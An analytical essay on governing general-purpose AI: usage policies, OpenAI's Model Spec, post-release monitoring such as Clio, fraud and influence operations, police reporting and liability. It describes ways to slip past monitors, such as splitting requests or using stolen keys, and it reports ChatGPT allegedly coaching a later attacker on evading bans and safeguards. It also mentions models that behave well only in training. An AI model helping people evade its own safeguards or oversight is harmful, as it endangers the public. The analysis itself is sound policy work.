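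These difficulties are a reason to avoid a precise limit for now, but not to give up the tests. OpenAI could add extreme persuasion to its Research Categories, which already include nuclear weapons, instead of leaving it to usage rules. Existing experiments suggest it would be a warning if a new model's persuasive effects no longer faded over several months, if people made major sacrifices at its request, or if it beat expert persuaders even when limited to human speed. A developer that saw any of these would have good reason to delay general release until it understood why.

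## Usage policies and rules for model behaviour

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it left the subject mainly to its usage policy and its Model Spec, neither of which has capability thresholds. The usage policy sets contractual rules on what customers may do with OpenAI's models, and the Model Spec describes how the models should behave.

A customer who breaks a usage policy can lose access to the model. The developer trains the model to follow a model specification, so a user who asks for something the specification rules out should get a refusal or a safer answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the specification as a complement to the Preparedness Framework. Usage policies and specifications can both cover ordinary writing because neither depends on how capable the model is.

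### One request under both sets of rules

Suppose a candidate for mayor opposes the closure of a local hospital. The campaign has a list of 5,000 voters with their ages and occupations, and a volunteer asks ChatGPT to write a different email to each voter. A retired nurse would get one about staffing, and a young parent would get one about the distance to the next emergency ward. The emails would contain only true claims, and the volunteer would read each one before sending it.

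OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, ban political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as making or distributing "scaled" messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Examples include messages written for individuals or groups of voters, even if a person reviews them first. A candidate may still use ChatGPT to draft a speech, think up slogans or summarise polls for staff. The ban therefore targets the volume of messages, which suits a harm that grows as messages become easier to produce.

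OpenAI's stated reason for the ban is to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. In effect, the company is delaying one use of its models while other uses continue. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) ties the ban to a period in which campaigns, policymakers and companies are still developing norms, a much vaguer condition than passing a safety test.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October version, gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Below them are OpenAI's system rules, then instructions from the developer (here, a business building on the model), then those from the user, and finally guidelines that context is enough to override. The model should collect all the instructions that might apply, discard any that conflict with a higher-level instruction or have been replaced by a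 later one at the same level, and follow the rest.

The volunteer's request has user authority, so the model should carry it out unless a higher rule forbids it. The closest such rule is about manipulation. In the 2025 version, OpenAI commits not to allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists an earlier top-level rule against helping with targeted manipulation of political views. Truthful emails about a hospital are targeted but arguably not manipulative, so the volunteer could break the contract without asking for anything the model's rules clearly forbid.

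OpenAI replaced that version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 with one organised around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

### Purpose and context

The request is harder to recognise if the campaign uses software. A program could send 5,000 requests, each for a friendly 80-word email to one person about the hospital, and add the candidate's name afterwards. Each request would look as if it came from a worried neighbour. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can rarely determine a user's intent or what will happen to its answer. It also notes that when a business's software calls the model directly, the model cannot determine whether there is a separate end user or what that person sees.

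Many rules about general capabilities depend on the user's intent. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids impersonating someone without disclosure, or passing off AI output as purely human work, only if the user does it "in order to deceive". An investigator who finds an impersonator's script in a fraud case can apply this rule easily, but a model has to decide whether to write the script before anyone has used it.

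More context sometimes helps. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new Model Spec explains how the model should use past conversations and memories to infer a person's intent. If the volunteer had spent a week planning the campaign in the same ChatGPT account, the model might infer what the emails were for. It could not do so from 5,000 unconnected requests, and a user can deceive it by inventing a context.

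When there is little evidence of a user's intentions, OpenAI wants its models to assume they are good. In one of its examples, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification. This is a sensible default, given how few writing requests are malicious, but it also means someone writing a fake charity appeal will usually get help. OpenAI's examples are supposed to show the model where the boundaries are, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about difficult cases.

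Some rules restrict how the output looks, so they work without identifying the user's intent. Before the midterms, ChatGPT began to draw scenes of election interference, and images that might discourage voting, as cartoons instead of realistic pictures. A satirist can still make a point with a cartoon, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to pass it off as a news photograph. This works because few people need a realistic picture of ballot-stuffing. It is hard to think of an equivalent for prose, since an email that looked obviously artificial would be less useful to everyone.

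### Where the companies differ

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is much longer than Google's and covers many of the same subjects as OpenAI's. The three companies agree on fraud but disagree on campaigning.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Banned, as is using a person's likeness or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people | Banned, including bots that pose as humans, but clearly disclosed parody is allowed | Banned if undisclosed and meant to deceive |
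| Fraud | Banned, along with scams and spam | Banned, along with phishing, forged documents and predatory schemes | Banned, along with scams and phishing |
| Political campaigning | Banned at scale, even if honest | No general ban, but bans on false claims, fake personas and hidden automation | No general ban, but a ban on misleading claims about democratic processes if meant to deceive |
| Emotional dependence | Not named | Not named | Not named |

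A rule against fraud is easy to agree on because no honest customer needs to commit fraud, but the rule doesn't prevent it. Reuters (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that scammers used a group of ChatGPT accounts to run a dating scam that targeted Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month.

AI has many honest uses in campaigning, but Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* describes a ban on all use of the company's tools for campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic later narrowed the ban to uses that deceived people, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters, according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. The current policy no longer names voter targeting, although its rules on surveillance and profiling still limit how a campaign may collect information about people.

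The mayoral candidate could therefore probably use Anthropic's or Google's models for the 5,000 emails, though Anthropic would require that automated messages on this scale not hide that an AI wrote them. OpenAI's ban sends such customers to its competitors, as withholding a fluent model would, but OpenAI loses far less because it gives up one kind of business and can still sell the model for other uses.

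Neither rule is clearly better. A ban on deception targets the actual wrong and allows honest campaigns, including small ones that cannot afford writers. But the developer often cannot tell whether a claim about a local hospital is true. A ban on high-volume messaging is easier to enforce, since the developer can look for thousands of similar messages from one account without judging any of them, but it also stops honest candidates from reaching voters with mass messages.

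### How the rules reach other businesses

Many people use these models through another company's product, so the rules have to be passed on through a series of contracts. Anthropic applies its policy to businesses that build on its models, customers of cloud providers and resellers, and end users of the resulting products. Any business that offers the public a chatbot based on Claude must tell people they are talking to an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface.

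OpenAI requires prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for products that only use a model to power a feature. A firm selling email software to the mayoral campaign would therefore probably not need approval. The firm would be in the best position to notice what the campaign was doing, but it would have a commercial reason not to look.

OpenAI used to check more in advance, including by reviewing applications. According to the history published with its policy, it clarified in February 2021 that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. In October 2022 it stopped making businesses wait for approval, and the following month it dropped the requirement to register applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Reviewing each product gives a developer some of the context that a model lacks, but it would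 be very hard to do for everything that businesses now build.

A case from January 2024 shows the reach and limits of these contracts. The start-up Delphi had used OpenAI's technology to build Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Congressman Dean Phillips. Its client was a super PAC, an independent political fundraising group, that supported his presidential bid. OpenAI cut off Delphi's access, but the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

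The developer of an open-weight model can write the same prohibitions into its licence, but it has no account to suspend and usually no way to see what people do with their copies. It would have to learn of a violation from someone else and then go to court. OpenAI has this problem too, since it released two open-weight models in August 2025.

A business can also change how a model behaves. OpenAI says truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that explicit instructions can override, so a shop's assistant may openly favour the shop's own products. For ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose. It also says it does not intend to optimise answers for revenue or for time in the product that doesn't benefit the user. It encourages other businesses to follow its principles for ChatGPT but doesn't require them to.

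These promises are relevant to the worry that an AI company might slant its chatbot's political answers. They give critics a published standard to hold the company to, and OpenAI tests its models for political bias. But OpenAI writes the standard and can change it, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a slant is deliberate or an accident of training.

### Harms without a rule-breaker

None of the three usage policies mentions emotional dependence, though some clauses address related conduct. OpenAI forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and Anthropic forbids products that use manipulative techniques to distort behaviour by impairing decisions. Either rule might cover an app designed to make lonely people dependent on it, but neither would apply to a lonely person who talks to an ordinary chatbot every evening and gradually stops calling friends, because nobody has misused anything.

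Other slow harms fall outside usage policies in the same way. OpenAI bans academic dishonesty, but a student who practises with an AI tutor and learns less as a result has not cheated. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review individual medical advice before a patient receives it, and the business to disclose that AI helped produce it. These rules would help when a business's chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine. But they exempt explanations of advice that a professional has already given. That exemption would probably cover much of a hospital's translation, so a hospital could replace all its interpreters with AI and stay within the policy.

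A model specification can do more here, because it applies even when the user is doing nothing wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its specification. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the section as discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the model. The section's examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. OpenAI made this a root rule, so a business that builds a companion app on its models is not supposed to be able to turn it off. In December, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should encourage the involvement of parents or other trusted adults when there are credible signs of risk.

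Such a rule is easier to apply to a single reply than to a habit that builds up over months of reasonable replies. To address the habit, the model would need a memory of earlier conversations and a rough standard for how much is too much, which probably differs from person to person.

Writing a rule also doesn't ensure that the model follows it. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do. It says models may fall short of the text because training lags behind a change, accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour, or produces a model that behaves well in training for the wrong reasons and then badly in new situations. OpenAI has published test scenarios to check compliance and reports that its models have improved. Since the company designed both the rules and the tests, the reported improvement is better evidence that the training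 works than that the rules prevent harm.

### Withdrawing a model for its behaviour

Developers can often fix a model's bad behaviour, unlike its fluency, without removing a useful ability. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was rolling back an update to its o4-mini model that it had released less than a week earlier. OpenAI had meant the update to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

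The company had a measurement that had got worse and a previous version to return to. It did not need a capability threshold, or an account of how the model might cause a catastrophe, to act. Users also lost little, only a few days' worth of improvement.

Flattery could be treated similarly. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make its answers more concise and reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The change applied to people on free and low-cost plans and those who had not signed in, but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. A model that praises every business idea has the same fluency as one that points out the flaws, but different tendencies, which more training can change.

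A developer could therefore reasonably hold back a new model because it flattered people too much. Testers could give the model a set of bad business plans, count how often it praised them, and compare the result with an earlier model's. The developer could retrain and retest the model, then release it when the score was acceptable. This resembles the pause rule for dangerous capabilities, but it applies to a propensity.

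The method depends on the fault showing up quickly. OpenAI caught the o4-mini problem within a week because automated tools were checking the model's content. An update that made users slightly more dependent each month might not trigger any flags, and by the time anyone noticed, the company might have replaced the model several times.

### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested the rules on campaigning. OpenAI kept its ban on scaled campaign messages, stated that the ban covered images and video, and refused to carry political advertisements in ChatGPT. The restrictions did not keep AI out of political advertising. Nieman Lab, citing Poynter, reported in November that by one count campaigns and political groups had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads.

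The total doesn't show whether anyone broke these rules, because it doesn't identify which company's model made each ad. Much of the material may have come from tools whose terms allow it. An honest ad made with a Google model would not violate Google's policy merely because it was political. An ad made with a downloaded model might be beyond any developer's control.

It is also unclear how OpenAI's own rule applies to a conventional television ad. The company tells campaigns to ask whether they are creating a workflow that produces or adapts messages at scale, or automates their distribution. A video shown to ten million people is large-scale advocacy, but a person may have made it by hand, using AI only for one shot of a factory.

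Disclosure rules also leave gaps. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them had no disclosure. Google's policy prohibits misrepresenting AI content as purely human work in order to deceive, so leaving out a label is not in itself a violation. Anthropic's rule covers undisclosed synthetic media that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or news outlet, which would not include an AI-generated scene of a factory.

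The most serious limitation is that the $187 million measures what it cost to promote the ads. A single expensive video could account for millions of dollars of it. The 5,000 emails about the hospital would add almost nothing. Even a million personalised messages at one cent each would cost only $10,000, about 0.005% of the total. The figure is therefore least informative about cheap, individual messages sent in bulk, the kind OpenAI's rule most clearly prohibits.

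Measuring compliance requires knowing how many campaigns tried to use each model for forbidden work, how many the developer stopped, and how many got through. Developers have most of the data on the first two, but nobody knows how many got through, because a campaign email that gets past the rules looks like any other email.

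## Monitoring use after release

Post-deployment monitoring means watching how people use a released model in order to find and stop misuse. It suits general capabilities because the evidence of harm often lies in a pattern of use rather than in any single answer. A developer can learn almost nothing from one email about a hospital closure, but 5,000 such emails from the same account look like a campaign. OpenAI prefers monitoring to pre-release testing for dealing with manipulation.

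### From a conversation to a ban

Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write to pensioners asking for donations to fake charities. The developer logs the conversations, and automated classifiers score each one for signs of forbidden use. A single appeal for donations scores low. But when the developer groups conversations by account, it finds 300 appeals that name different charities but give the same bank details, which is enough to send the account to a human reviewer, who reads the conversations and decides whether the user has broken the rules.

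The developer can then warn the user or suspend or close the account, and investigators may look for connected accounts. In serious cases the developer also tells the police or other companies, or publishes its findings. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* adds that the company's enforcement staff pass what they learn to the teams that work on safety earlier in development.

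Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. More abuse, more users or better detection could each explain the rise, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which did. Some of the bans may be unrelated to what users asked the model, since Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban.

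Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same half-year, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the company bans the wrong person, because a spammer who loses a thousand automated accounts has little reason to appeal, and an honest user may move to another chatbot instead.

### Patterns across accounts

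People send chatbots millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read, and many of them are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to study use without having staff read the conversations. A model extracts the main features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Clio then groups conversations with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio also arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can go from a broad category, such as writing assistance, to a specific one, such as help with a dark comedy.

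The researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

To protect privacy, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives an example in which the minimum is 50 conversations. Another model then removes groups whose summaries still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the final output. But they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from this kind of summary.

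The protections are also weaker when Anthropic uses Clio to look for offenders. For this safety work, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can also trace the results to individual accounts, so they can identify who is behind a scam that Clio finds.

Used this way, Clio found a network of accounts that all requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that checked them one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to abuse the service, and removed them. Because Clio compares meaning rather than exact wording, it can also group requests that a search for repeated phrases would miss. It could probably find the 5,000 hospital emails even if the campaign's software worded every request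 differently.

Anthropic also ran Clio on political conversations before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules banned at the time. This showed that monitoring could enforce a broad rule against campaigning. It is weaker evidence that monitoring can find deception, because identifying deception depends on facts outside the conversation.

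Clio also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's usual classifiers. They had wrongly flagged players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and people who wanted help with their résumés, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details. They had also often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked only for a translation.

Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's results as leads to investigate, and Anthropic does not automatically ban users based on them. Clio cannot establish what a user intends or prove that a kind of misuse is absent. It is also unsuited to finding a single extreme case, because it identifies patterns shared by many conversations.

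### Why most first alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, of whom 10,000 (1 in 100,000) are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 9,900 malicious users and about 1 million innocent ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

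This problem arises mostly because misuse is rare. If 1 user in 1,000 were malicious, about half of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

A second stage can check the flagged accounts more thoroughly, for example by having a stronger model read each account's full history. Suppose this check still flags 95% of the malicious accounts and clears 99% of the honest ones. Human reviewers then read the accounts that are still flagged and, of those that remain, ban 90% of the malicious ones and 2% of the honest ones.

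| Stage | Malicious accounts still flagged | Honest accounts still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 9,900 | about 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Check of the full history | 9,405 | about 10,000 | 48% |
| Human review | about 8,465 | about 200 | 98% |

The second stage makes human review practical. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per account and works 1,600 hours a year, checking everyone the first classifier flagged would take about 158 full-time reviewers, but three could check the accounts still flagged after the second stage.

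But each stage also misses some malicious users. The first classifier misses 100, and the process as a whole misses more than 1,500. The process also intrudes on privacy, since software scans the full histories of a million honest people and human reviewers read those of 10,000.

The example optimistically assumes that the stages make independent mistakes. The first classifier, the second model and a hurried reviewer might all misclassify a novelist writing about a confidence trickster, and for the same reason. Each stage would then bring less improvement than the table suggests.

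The false alarm rate also depends on whether the developer counts users or messages. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A single flag is therefore very weak evidence of misuse by a frequent user, though several in a short time are much stronger evidence. This is another reason to group conversations by account before a person reads any of them.

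How accurate the flags need to be depends on what the developer does with them. If only 1% of flags are right, the developer might still reasonably show a warning about scams, because an honest user loses only a few seconds. Closing accounts on the same evidence would punish about a million honest users to stop 9,900 scammers.

### What monitoring has found: fraud

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Its later cases show how fraudsters use fluent text, which a chatbot can write for every stage of a scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a typical scam into the "ping", which makes contact, the "zing", which stirs up emotion, and the "sting", which takes the money.

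The dating scam aimed at Indonesian men used ChatGPT to create its advertisements and a separate AI chatbot as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed victims to pay for a series of "tasks". The network also had ChatGPT produce daily reports estimating how much money workers could extract from each target. In isolated cases, people asking the model for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

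A second ring sought out people who had already lost money to fraud. Its members posed as lawyers who could recover the losses, and used OpenAI's models to make false credentials, including a New York bar membership card. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets. Translation is hard for a monitor to judge because many of the messages, taken alone, could belong to a real law firm.

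OpenAI is cautious in estimating how much harm these rings did. The dating scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but the company could not verify this, and criminals may exaggerate to impress their bosses. A developer sees the scammer's side of the fraud but not the payment, which is visible to the victim's bank.

OpenAI has continued to find similar operations. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported in August 2026 that the company had banned the accounts of a ring in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. The ring ran romance, investment and fake-police scams.

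A test of persuasive writing would not detect how AI has changed phishing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to automate much of its work. Its AI workflows researched and registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and monitored for successful break-ins. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and embassies. AI saved labour at every step of the attack, not only in writing the emails.

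Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel activity it had found between December 2025 and August 2026, and it states that they are not typical misuse. Someone who read only such reports would expect misuse to come from spies and organised gangs, and would learn little about ordinary fraudsters who send a few dozen letters and are never investigated.

### Influence operations and their audiences

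Influence operations are covert attempts to sway public opinion. They leave better evidence of their reach because much of the material is public. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, where a higher category means an operation has spread further beyond its own accounts. The table covers five operations OpenAI reported in 2025 and 2026, with two similar Chinese campaigns sharing a row.

| Operation | What the operators published | Known reach |
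|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns about US technology policy | Comments and cartoons from fake accounts | Little or no response to most posts |
| Newstop Africa | Posts, and videos with an AI newsreader | 172 followers on X and about 255,000 views on YouTube |
| Iranian fake journalists | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Forged leaks and scripted recordings | Fact-checks and official denials |

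OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the two Chinese campaigns. For Newstop Africa, OpenAI (2025) found no sign that other people had re-shared the videos or that news media had cited them. A view count is therefore weak evidence of influence, and so is the size of an outlet's following, since most followers may never have seen the Iranian articles.

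The Russian operation was more successful. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that recruited people in Latin America, apparently without telling them who was behind it. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the recruits' own research, done in good faith. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5, the highest category of any operation it had disrupted.

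Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. The most effective operation therefore depended relatively little on AI-written propaganda. Monitoring was still valuable because the operators' paperwork showed investigators the whole scheme, including parts that involved no AI. Similarly, in August an inquiry into AI-generated posts led OpenAI to a supposed institute whose website contained copied academic work (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

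Distribution seems to matter more than the text. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and thought the popularity of the posting accounts was a likely reason. But AI can also help with distribution. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a commercial influence service had used Claude to decide when its fake accounts should comment on, like or re-share other people's posts.

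The companies also have their own interests. One of the Chinese campaigns criticised American data centres, which OpenAI wants to build, and CyberScoop pointed out that the company was not a neutral party. OpenAI did not claim that the campaign had shifted public opinion, which makes its account more credible. But outsiders cannot check which cases a company has decided not to publish.

### Caught is not the same as prevented

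A count of banned accounts measures what a developer caught, but knowing what it prevented would require finding out what the users did next. For example, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

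The refusal may still have made the campaign slower or worse, but OpenAI could not measure that. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so it did not depend on one chatbot. A lone fraudster who speaks only one language might find a ban much more disruptive.

The Iranian operation placed articles over 15 months. Antoniuk reports that the first appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month OpenAI announced the bans. An operation that runs this long has finished most of its work before anyone stops it.

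Official statistics on fraud losses, which miss many unreported cases, can't show whether monitoring works either. Losses might rise even when monitoring is working well, if fraud would otherwise have risen faster. A better test would follow particular scam rings after a developer bans them. With help from messaging services and banks, the developer could check whether a ring's messaging accounts became inactive and whether payments to it fell.

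### When to tell the police

Banning someone from a chatbot doesn't stop them from carrying out a plan to hurt people. In February 2026, an 18-year-old whom OpenAI had already banned once carried out a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) relays a claim that ChatGPT gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban.

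British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that the company flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations but failed to warn police, and that it did not deliver promised safety reforms despite public apologies from its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The content of the conversations is less certain. The magazine *Mother Jones* published an account of them in September. In that account, ChatGPT also advised the attacker on getting around its safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources. Canada's federal government said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions'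 about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the article's author was still waiting for answers from the company.

The case for telling the police is that a developer may be the only organisation that has seen a person describe a violent plan. If it only closes the account, it can no longer monitor that person, and no one else learns of the plan. Police can ask companies for data, and Anthropic handles emergency requests of this kind, but the police have to know whom to ask about.

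One argument against wider reporting is that mass violence has a far lower base rate than fraud. Suppose 100 of the billion users are planning an attack. A process that identified 90 of them and wrongly reported only 1 in 100,000 of the others would send police the names of about 10,000 people who were not planning an attack. Fewer than 1 report in 100 would be correct. Some of the people wrongly reported would be writing thrillers, and others would be describing thoughts they did not intend to act on.

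A mistaken report can do serious harm. A visit from armed officers is dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and a police record may outlast the misunderstanding. If people learn that a chatbot may report them, they may stop mentioning frightening thoughts, and the chatbot won't be able to direct them to help. Companies also operate in many countries, and a government that considers its critics a threat would welcome a general duty to report "threats". Clio is much less intrusive than a call to the police, yet Tamkin and colleagues worry that users may find even Clio invasive and lose trust in the service.

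These are strong objections to reporting people solely because a classifier flagged them. They are weaker when a trained person has read the conversations and found a named target, a date or access to a weapon. Few honest users' conversations would contain such details, so a much larger share of the reports would be right. How far this applies to Tumbler Ridge depends on what OpenAI's staff saw and when, which are matters for the court.

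Child sexual abuse material is easier to refer than violent conversations because the files can often be identified with little doubt and a specialist organisation exists to receive the reports. Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and more than four-fifths came from comparing uploaded files with known illegal images. There is no list of known examples to match violent conversations against, so someone has to judge what each one means.

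Companies could at least decide more consistently when to report users to the police. They could publish their criteria, require a second reviewer to sign off when staff ban someone over violence but decide not to report them, and record the reasons. These steps would apply only to the few accounts that staff had already examined, so they would add little surveillance of other users.

### What monitoring cannot reach

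Developers cannot monitor the copies of open-weight models that people run on their own computers. The Chinese campaigners used locally run models as well as ChatGPT, and OpenAI found that they relied especially on Chinese ones. Strict monitoring by one company may therefore shift some misuse to models that nobody monitors.

Some misuse still takes place on monitored services. The operators behind the two campaigns about American technology policy disguised their location to use ChatGPT, although they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI could not determine why. Monitoring remains worthwhile as long as some offenders prefer a monitored service, but that preference may not last as downloadable models improve.

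Private deployments create another gap. Tamkin and colleagues exclude some trusted organisations from Clio, even for safety investigations, because Anthropic has agreed not to retain their data. Such agreements are reasonable, since a hospital or law firm may be unable to use a service that stores its clients' secrets. But they make a dishonest employee of a trusted organisation harder to find, and the organisation has to do the monitoring itself.

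Grouping activity by account also fails when an offender uses someone else's account. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the developer, this kind of activity initially looks like an established customer doing more work than usual. An offender may also divide a job among several companies' models, so that no developer sees enough of it to be suspicious. Companies can share what they know about offenders, but this means passing more information about users between firms.

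The largest gap in monitoring is harm from use that breaks no rule. The student's use of the AI tutor and the lonely person's use of the chatbot would pass every stage of review, as they should. Clio might show that conversations were getting longer or were more often about loneliness, but not whether lonely users had stopped calling their friends, because it analyzes only their conversations with the chatbot.

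Tamkin and colleagues recommend combining usage monitoring with surveys and studies of real-world effects. A developer could ask volunteers about their social lives every few months and, with their consent, compare the answers with how they used the chatbot. These surveys would not detect translation errors at a hospital that has replaced its interpreters with a chatbot. The logs would contain the patient's words and a fluent translation, and only someone who spoke both languages could find the error.

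## Liability for harm

Monitoring shows a developer what people type into a chatbot, but seldom what happens to them afterwards. A lawsuit starts with an injury, and a court decides whether the developer has to pay for it. Liability, the legal obligation to pay for harm, covers harm from a wrong medical dose as well as harm from a weapon, and nobody has to name a dangerous ability or set a threshold beforehand. It can also influence developers that no one sues, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to prevent it.

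### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the safe dose of a common medicine, follows an answer that is too high and ends up in hospital. In most English-speaking countries, a patient who sues the developer for negligence has to prove four things, none of which requires a score for the model's medical ability. The first is that the developer owed the patient a duty of reasonable care. The second is that it breached that duty, perhaps by ignoring tests in which the model often got doses wrong. The third is that the breach caused the injury, so a patient who would have taken too much anyway loses the case. The fourth is that the patient suffered damage that the law recognises, such as an injury or a hospital bill.

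Negligence is only one kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Who usually brings it | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured person | The company was careless, and this caused the injury |
| Product liability | The injured person | A defect or a missing warning caused the injury |
| Strict liability for an activity | The injured person | The activity caused the injury, however careful the company was |
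| Consumer protection | A state, or sometimes a customer | The company misled consumers or treated them unfairly |

Strict liability means the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Product liability is often strict, but the claimant still has to identify a defect. Strict liability for an activity removes that requirement too, and courts have traditionally reserved it for unusually dangerous work such as blasting. If they applied it to chatbots, a developer would pay for every injury caused by a chatbot's wrong dosage advice, including those that the best available testing could not have prevented.

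*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules by the incentives they create. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the injuries that remain, however many people use its product. Under strict liability it pays for those too, so it has a reason to consider whether its chatbot should answer medical questions at all. For a general-purpose chatbot that could be a bad result, because the developer would pay for wrong answers but earn little extra for right ones, and it might stop answering people who have no doctor to ask.

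A state that sues under consumer-protection law usually doesn't need to prove that a particular person was harmed. It can focus on what the company told the public, which helps when an injury is plausible across a large population but hard to prove in any one case. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, without making its product any safer.

### A million small injuries

Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on a precaution that would prevent $100 of harm to each of 1 million people. Preventing $100 million of harm for that price is worthwhile for society. But if only 2% of the victims would sue and recover their losses, the developer expects to pay $2 million in damages, so it saves $8 million by skipping the precaution. The precaution would save the developer money only if more than 10% sued. The actual share would probably be below 2%, since few people would hire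 a lawyer to recover $100.

The example is a simple version of a model by the economist Steven Shavell. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company chooses the level of care, x, that minimises

**x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)**

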